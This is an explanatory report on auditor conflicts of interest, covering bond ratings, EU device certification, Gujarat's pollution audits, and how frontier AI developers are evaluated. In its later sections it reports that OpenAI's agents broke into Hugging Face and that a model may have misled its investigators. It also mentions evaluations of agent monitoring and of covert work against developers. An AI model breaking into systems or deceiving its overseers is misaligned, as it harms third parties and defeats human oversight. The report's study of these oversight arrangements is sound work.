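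A favourable rating greatly reduces the amount an insurer sets aside for a bond. For a $100 million bond, that amount is about $1.5 million if the bond is rated BBB, and more than twice that if it is rated BB+, two notches lower. Insurers increasingly use private letter ratings, which the public never sees. Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*, citing a Columbia Business School study, reports that insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025. Three smaller agencies supply about 86 per cent of these ratings.

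The Columbia study compared bonds with the same grade and found that privately rated ones were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss. It estimates that private ratings are two or three notches too high. Two agencies that sell private ratings dispute the study. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that Morningstar DBRS called the conclusions "severely flawed", partly because the study lumps all agencies together. KBRA published a rebuttal. Both agencies say they apply the same standards to public and private ratings.

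*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It found that investors demanded an extra 1.26 percentage points of yield on privately rated bonds, about the difference in yield between bonds rated A- and BBB-. Part of this premium compensated investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so it overstates how much the ratings were inflated. But investment-grade bonds with private ratings also defaulted at 0.43 per cent a year, against 0.09 per cent for those with public ratings. Among riskier bonds, default rates differed little. Only 64 privately rated bonds defaulted in the sample, so the exact default rates are uncertain.

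Drexler and Polacek found that the insurers that stood to lose most from new capital rules increased their use of private ratings most, which suggests that they wanted the capital relief more than the privacy. They also found that, after accounting for a bond's yield, its private rating added almost no information about its chance of default. Investors had already priced in the risk, but the regulator was relying on the inflated ratings.

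Investors paid for these ratings, which also complicates the usual criticism of issuer payment. Investors who want an accurate warning may pay for a strict rating, but an insurer that wants to hold less capital wants a lenient one, as does a bank selling a CDO.

State regulators have been slow to respond. The NAIC's staff once compared their own grades for 109 securities with later private ratings and found that the private ratings were three notches higher on average. The NAIC retracted the report after the industry objected. The NAIC (2026) reports that its power to challenge individual ratings is now in operation. In the autumn it was also working on a framework for checking the agencies, which it hoped to adopt by the end of the year.

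The SEC has been firmer with Egan-Jones, one of the three main suppliers. In 2013 it withdrew the agency's official status for asset-backed and government securities after finding that Egan-Jones had overstated its experience. The SEC (2026) refused in March to exempt the agency from a rule against rating any client that provides 10 per cent or more of an agency's revenue, and in August refused to restore the lost status. Weeks later Egan-Jones hired a former branch chief from the SEC's ratings office (Jarvis, 2026, *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*). Egan-Jones (2026) points out that it keeps its status for companies, banks and insurers, and its recognition by the NAIC. The SEC has never withdrawn official status from Moody's, S&P or Fitch.

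### The breast implants nobody tested

Europe has a similar system for medical devices. Since the 1990s, the manufacturer of any device riskier than a bandage has generally needed a certificate from a "notified body", a certifier (usually private) designated by a national government. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body. A certificate from any notified body lets the device carry the CE mark and be sold throughout the European Union, so a manufacturer needs to find only one lenient body.

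The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, in 1997. PIP then filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which let employees hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors checked the company's quality system and design file, but never examined its purchasing records or had an implant tested. A test might have exposed the fraud, and so might the purchasing records, because PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of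 ruptures. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later went to prison.

TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it. The EU's highest court gave this defence some support in 2017, when it held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless it had evidence that a device might not comply. Surgeons and patients had therefore relied on the certificate as assurance of more than the auditors were obliged to check.

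PIP needed the certificate to sell its implants, however little checking lay behind it, just as a bank needed an AAA rating to sell a CDO to investors whose own rules required one. In both cases official status created the demand, but that status did not depend on anyone inspecting the checker's work. It also weakened the threat of a ruined reputation, because L in the honesty condition is small if clients must keep buying certificates from a short official list after a scandal. Moody's and S&P kept their dominant position after 2008, and TÜV Rheinland qualified as a notified body under the EU's stricter new rules in 2019.

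Device certification is harder than bond rating because patients cannot look inside an implant, and surgeons saw the problem only when implants began to rupture. A bond investor who distrusts a rating can demand a higher yield, as the buyers of privately rated bonds did.

### Stricter supervision and the queue it caused

National governments had supervised their own notified bodies, some much more carefully than others. In 2012 reporters from the *Daily Telegraph* and the medical journal *BMJ* posed as the makers of a hip implant modelled on one already recalled as dangerous, and found a notified body willing to approve it.

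From 2013, teams from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing each certifier, so a government could no longer quietly protect a weak one that brought in business. The Commission also told certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers and test samples. Some certifiers lost all or part of their designation, and others stopped certifying medical devices. The number of certifiers fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 by 2017.

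This is good evidence that outsiders found faults that national supervisors had missed or tolerated. Europe had no reliable count of device failures before or after, so it does not show that patients became safer.

A regulation passed in 2017 made joint assessments a legal requirement and forced every certifier to apply again under tougher standards. It also required more clinical evidence from manufacturers and moved many products into higher risk classes. This increased the work while the number of certifiers was shrinking. The first certifier did not qualify until January 2019, and only about 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic.

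More than 20,000 old certificates needed replacing. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Some manufacturers warned that they would withdraw older or rarely used devices, including ones for children, because a new certificate would cost more than the product earned. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

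Manufacturers caused part of the delay, since many applied late or with incomplete files. But because the EU had made certificates compulsory, it could not enforce its new standards on schedule without taking useful devices away from patients. Thousands of devices have stayed on sale with certificates issued under the old rules.

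## Does it help to change who appoints and pays the checker?

The SEC let the plan to assign rating agencies lapse without a trial, but the Indian state of Gujarat tried the same idea on the auditors who measure factory pollution. Its trial is probably the best evidence on what happens when a firm can no longer choose or pay its checker.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and in response the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to file an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

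The court had foreseen some conflicts of interest. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report, but these safeguards did little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

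The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. From 2009 about half of them carried on as before. The other half came under a new system for two years:

- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges went back unannounced and remeasured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
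- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end, the colleges also remeasured a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

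The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining. Some false reporting remained. For airborne particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

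Plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

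The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They were also the most likely to be punished. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

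### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant under it got all the parts. One clue is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, although the researchers did not randomise that change. Another is that, under the old system, auditors whose work the colleges had recently remeasured went on to report more accurately, which suggests that rechecks matter on their own.

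The honesty condition, p × L ≥ d × R, helps explain why the parts depend on each other. Random assignment brings d, the added chance of losing the client over an honest report, close to zero. But an auditor can still save money by inventing the readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly cost an auditor about $520 more than the usual shortcuts. If a supervisor catches one in five auditors who invent readings, getting caught has to cost more than $2,600, or nearly three audit fees, for honest work to be more profitable. Without rechecks, hardly any penalty would be large enough to deter cheating.

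Rechecking auditors' work without also assigning auditors to clients would be weak too, since a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. Paying auditors more, with no other change, would probably just make them richer.

### What happened afterwards

The pollution board approved the reforms in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and did not start them until 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would be assigned at random and have their work double-checked. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed charge.

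Gujarat fixed the client relationship but left out the double-checking that catches careless work. 3ie supported the experiment, and its *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board still had no on-site rechecks four years later. Officials read the auditors' reports themselves instead.

CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of the national auditor's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes a later review of 26 environmental audits. Some of the audits' figures did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors, and none of the audit reports were public. The state had also abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018. Pollution varies from day to day, so the mismatches do not prove that auditors were inventing readings again. But without on-site rechecks it is hard to know whether the 80 per cent improvement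 lasted.

Other states looked at the Gujarat model but did not change their own rules. In August 2025 the national government created a new profession of environmental auditors. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign projects at random and bar auditors with earlier consulting ties to the project. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) adds that industries may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that payment creates.

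### Garages and factories

Car owners in many places must have their exhaust tested, and they usually choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This measures d directly, which researchers have found hard to do for company auditors.

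Bennett and colleagues argue that competition makes garages more lenient, especially when they cannot compete on price. Setting fixed fees for auditors while letting the auditee choose the auditor is therefore risky, because leniency may then be the main way auditors can compete.

Tougher standards do not help much if testers can get around them. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

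*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 factories that supply international brands. Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also found fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before or had less training. The payer was not assigned at random, and suppliers with good conditions may be more willing to pay, so some of the difference could reflect better conditions rather than more lenient auditing. The finding on payment is nevertheless consistent with the results from Gujarat.

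### Three proposals for AI

Current American bills mostly leave the choice of auditor to the developer. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Three proposals would change who hires the auditor, who pays it, or both. None is fully worked out, so some entries here are only the most natural reading of a proposal.

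| Proposal | Who sets the fee | Who picks the auditor | Who can dismiss it | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Undecided: the fund or the developer | The fund, and the developer too if it controls access | Large contributors can threaten to give less |
| Assignment by the state | Undecided: officials, or the auditor and developer together | State officials | State officials | Officials may protect a local industry or punish a company they dislike |
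| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, which the developer has chosen | The insurer, though the developer can change insurers | The insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay |

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pooled fund would help small evaluators most, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes as vulnerable to becoming directly dependent on the companies they assess for money.

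A pool changes who pays the auditor, but not necessarily who picks it. If each developer could still choose its own auditor, auditors would have as much reason to please developers as before. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions because, with only a few frontier developers, one large contributor could block work it disliked by withholding its money, as American accountants did with the Public Oversight Board.

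In November 2026, a panel of four experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. One member, Gillian Hadfield, is known for proposing "regulatory markets," in which developers buy oversight from licensed private regulators.

This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat reform, and it would do the most to remove the fear of dismissal. It also needs a rule for setting fees, because developers who could bargain over the price after the assignment could pay too little for careful work, as plants in Gujarat did. The panel also suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for public computing facilities. If California set those fees itself, it would earn more by making audits expensive. This conflict is small, and California could easily avoid it by funding the facilities another way.

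A shortage of specialists is a more serious objection. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them volunteered than the experiment could use. AI assessment may call for experts in cybersecurity, mental health, privacy and physical safety, so a random draw from the whole list could send the wrong people. Limiting the draw to qualified evaluators with no ties to the developer might leave only one or two candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would probably suit AI audits too.

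The state may also have its own reasons to prefer a lenient auditor. California, for example, is home to some of the largest AI companies and would not want them to leave. A random draw by software, as in Gujarat, keeps officials from matching a favoured company with a friendly auditor, but officials still decide who gets on the list. They may also be able to set aside the auditor's findings. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that under India's new rules a government officer's findings override an auditor's when the two conflict, provided the officer gives written reasons and a senior official approves.

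**Compulsory insurance.** In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover, and the insurer would either employ specialists to assess the developer or hire an outside firm to do it. The assessor would then answer to the insurer, which loses money if the assessment is too generous.

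Relying on an insurer has an advantage over an ordinary audit because the insurer pays when harm occurs, whether or not anyone can show that the assessment was careless. Weil gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing body that fire insurers backed in 1894 because electrical fires put their own money at risk. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn, whereas an AI system can harm people who never chose to use it.

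A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that underpriced the risk would lose money on claims. This deterrent to leniency fails if developers can insure themselves through companies they own. It also fails for very large losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, and that its policy pays at most $10 billion. A $50 million safety measure that halves the risk would save the public an expected $250 million a year but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

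Weil accepts that premiums are unlikely to reflect such extreme risks, and wants public oversight to address them. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the costs of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that shared liability might lead developers to monitor one another and set up a mutual insurer. Developers would then own the insurer that assessed them, which would recreate the supervisory conflict, although the nuclear operators did well under a similar arrangement.

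Insurers also have little data for pricing catastrophic risks. Weil replies that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they can charge more when they are unsure. But insurers may not inspect their customers much. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security. Charging more for an uncertain risk is easier than measuring it, and an AI insurer could profit that way without improving anyone's safety.

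### From measuring smoke to judging AI

Smoke emissions are easy to recheck because the law sets a limit and a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later. But Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

A second team could recheck some of an AI auditor's work, much as it could recheck a chimney reading. With the same access as the auditor, it could rerun a test on the same version of a model, inspect security controls, or confirm that the auditor ran the tests it reported. The Gujarat results should carry over fairly well to this work if someone does the rechecks.

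These reforms carry over less well to the question of whether a model is safe enough to release. Two honest evaluators can disagree about that, and later events may never show which of them was right. Paying for accuracy is the hardest reform to copy, because an evaluator who is paid for agreeing with a second evaluator has a reason to guess what the second one will say. The evaluator would then lose money by giving an unusual warning, even if it was correct.

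Random assignment has a better chance of working here because it does not require anyone to know the right answer. It takes away the developer's power to replace a strict evaluator, whatever they disagree about. In the laboratory study by Moore and colleagues, changing who had supposedly hired the auditors made much less difference than the reform in Gujarat did. But the auditors in the laboratory were judging unclear cases, which is closer to what AI evaluators do.

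It would be unwise to expect another 80 per cent improvement, because many Gujarat auditors were apparently writing down numbers they had never measured, and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. AI evaluators are more likely to soften their wording, run a narrower set of tests, or choose not to ask a question. Assignment could reduce these faults too, but a regulator would find it hard to tell by how much. It could assign a second evaluator to a random share of assessments and compare the two reports, but there are so few frontier developers that only a large difference would show up.

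## Who audits AI systems today, and how well has it worked?

A regulator that wanted to assign evaluators to frontier developers at random, as Gujarat does with pollution auditors, would have few to draw from. CNBC (2026) describes a field of small groups, mostly nonprofits, alongside some large accounting and consulting firms. METR, probably the best-known evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the developers it assesses employ thousands.

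| Supplier | What it provides | What it checks against | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators | Tests of what models can do and how they behave; investigations of incidents | Mostly their own methods | Donors, developers or both |
| Testing companies | Benchmarks, and tools for inspecting models | Mostly their own methods | Customers and investors |
| Accounting and consulting firms | SOC 2 reports, audits required by law, tests of safeguards | The client's stated controls, or a law | The auditee |
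| Management-system certifiers | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | A published standard | The auditee |
| Bias auditors | Statistics on how hiring software treats different groups | A formula set by law | The employer or the software's maker |
| Government institutes | Tests of models, often before release | Mostly their own methods | Taxpayers |

The evaluators examine the models most closely, but they have no agreed standard for what counts as a pass. The certifiers do have a settled standard, the most settled of any group, though their work involves the least scrutiny of the models themselves. A developer can therefore collect a certificate, a SOC 2 report and a set of test results without any outsider having judged whether its model is safe enough to release.

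### Who pays the evaluators

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. It also refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers, which is stricter than its earlier policy. Barnes, writing as METR's chief in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, said it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its money. METR can probably afford to be strict now. CNBC reports that in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

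Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, generally asks clients for the market rate. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay. It does not accept fees that depend on the result, or separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. These rules do not stop a dissatisfied client from hiring a different evaluator next time.

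FAR.AI, another nonprofit, also charges developers market rates to avoid subsidising them, but it caps their share of its revenue at 10 per cent, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. The cap is a sensible way to limit R, the value of the client in the honesty condition, because losing every developer at once would cost FAR.AI at most a tenth of its income. An organisation that only audits frontier developers could not adopt such a cap.

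Transluce builds tools for monitoring AI agents and examining their inner workings, and it asks the public for donations. Its fundraising page, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, lists among its achievements that developers have used its systems to align models such as Claude 4. This suggests the tools are useful, but it would also give Transluce a slight conflict of interest in judging how well that alignment had worked.

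A group funded by donations can depend on one donor, much as an auditor can depend on one client. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and tracks the industry, lists every gift of $70,000 or more in *Our funding*. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. A donor that large could end much of the group's work by stopping its gifts, but it is not the company being tested.

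Government institutes that test AI systems don't need fees or gifts. The two main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and the British one has a good record of finding specific faults. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. But the institutes test under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes as voluntary, so even government testers need the companies' continued consent.

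### What evaluators need besides money

METR takes no fees from developers, but its staff member Rif Saurous still described "soft pressure" to the California Senate. CalMatters quotes Saurous as saying that auditors keep up good relationships so that the labs will "want to continue to work with us". METR names only five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If one of them shuts an evaluator out, the evaluator loses a large part of what there is to evaluate.

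Computing power creates a milder dependence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from control of the computers, data, money and model access it requires. They count a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the evaluator controls it for the funded period, but count free credits from a developer as only partial control. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their tests but did not control these resources had at most partial independence.

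The same division appears among governments. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Its staff were credited as co-authors, but that does not mean they could repeat the test and check the results.

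Another issue is whether outside testers have permission to publish their findings. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models, "where possible and relevant". Such summaries are useful to readers, but the developer decides what is relevant.

Developers have good reasons to control what information leaves the company, since an evaluator that works inside several rival companies could carry secrets between them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. Its categories include its relationships with labs and its funding as well as technical secrets. The policy protects developers from leaks, but it also means that outsiders must take much about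 these relationships on trust.

Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small pool. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits and works on standards for them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Others move the other way, such as Herbie Bradley, quoted by CEPA, who helped set up the British institute and is now founding an AI startup. Former insiders know where to look for problems, and the field would be hard to staff without them. The greater worry is evaluators who hope to get a job at a developer next year, especially as Barnes says that METR must compete with developers' "skyrocketing" pay when it recruits.

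### The terms of METR's investigation of OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study what the agents had done. Their report is unusually open about the deal behind it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list these terms:

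- METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run its analysis.
- OpenAI first offered two days on its premises, then invited the researchers back twice, for six days in all.
- OpenAI set the dates to be covered. Its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat were out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms.
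- If OpenAI removed something important and the two sides could not agree how to describe the gap, METR could say so at the front of the report.

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions but say this awareness "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction. This is much better evidence than the second-hand remark about evaluators wanting to be let back in, because here evaluators describe the effect on their own work.

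TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI funded the investigation, was its subject and made the tool used to conduct it. The researchers had used an OpenAI model to read most of the material, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The money seems the least serious of these problems. The credits were worth less than 1 per cent of what METR had just raised, so METR could have paid for them, but it could not have bought the agents' transcripts, the days on site or the right to quote what it found there. A smaller evaluator might also have struggled to pay for the credits.

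In a second exercise that summer, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers got deep access to code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's own devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary and, unlike in the earlier exercise, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The two sets of terms date from the same few weeks, and a reader who saw only the published reports would have no reason to expect the terms to differ.

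### Promises and dismissals

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month President Trump presented technology executives with a one-page accord that encourages each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

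Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent. Anthropic has therefore chosen the firm that checks it and pays that firm's fees, which is the usual conflict of interest between an auditor and its client. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long run, and acknowledged that there is no settled way yet to pay for such work. It was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to test parts of the idea with their own money.

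OpenAI had not yet signed any contracts for embedded evaluators when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

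OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting and OpenAI's later statement, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI referred to a further breach of trust but did not explain what it was.

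Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have a good reason to dismiss someone who passes secrets to another organisation, and it may be unable to describe those secrets in public. It may also use its secrecy rules as a pretext. Either way, employees who have watched this happen will hesitate to talk to evaluators. Auditors rely on such conversations to learn which documents to ask for.

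### What the November contracts allow

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes it as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. The contracts vary a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
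|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
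| Transluce | The quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

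Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. In ISO/IEC's terms it may be a first-party check, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its own models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report that OpenAI recently considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That puts Goodfire in an odd position as an assessor of OpenAI, though the refusal counts in its favour.

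The other three contracts could produce real audit evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, distinguishes between confirming that a developer's assessment was sound and testing its safety claims by different methods. Transluce's contract is mainly for confirming assessments, while METR and Apollo can run their own experiments.

Apollo's terms on publication are better than those of the summer's monitoring exercise. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

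None of this gives assessors the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes Apollo a poor channel for employees with something embarrassing to report.

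Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, ideally with roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee has.

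Some of these critics have a quarrel with OpenAI. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing it, and Korbak, who calls Altman's promise an "overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", had just lost a job there. But they rely mostly on terms that OpenAI and its assessors published. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Even if all of that is true, the contracts can still fall well short of what Altman promised in September.

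The agreements are still better than what came before, and no law required OpenAI to sign them. The bigger gap is that, as thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments.

### What Brundage and colleagues found missing

Brundage and colleagues had already raised that gap as one of their main complaints in January. They argue that most assessments look at a model or a product, although much of the danger comes from the organisation around it. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, protect it poorly from theft, or overrule its safety staff, and testing the released product would reveal none of this.

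Published results also often leave unclear the exact conditions of a test, whether its result would hold in other conditions, and whether anyone softened or withheld bad news. Results go out of date quickly because a developer can change a model or the software around it within days of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse when they no longer hold.

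Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much an outsider has to take on trust, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and mostly assesses a particular system. The second requires more non-public information, less reliance on what the developer says and a wider look at the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the developer. The best practice in early 2026 reached only the first level, and the top two were not yet feasible. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

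By that measure, the announced terms of the November contracts seem to place them between the first two levels. The terms give access to a good deal of non-public material, but only for narrow questions about models. The reports may turn out better or worse than the terms suggest.

Some of the paper's many contributors stand to gain if audits become normal, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the product-testing company UL Solutions and an insurance startup. Accountants had a similar interest when they told Congress how much the country needed their profession. Still, the November announcements confirm several of the paper's points, including that contract terms differ from one assessor to the next.

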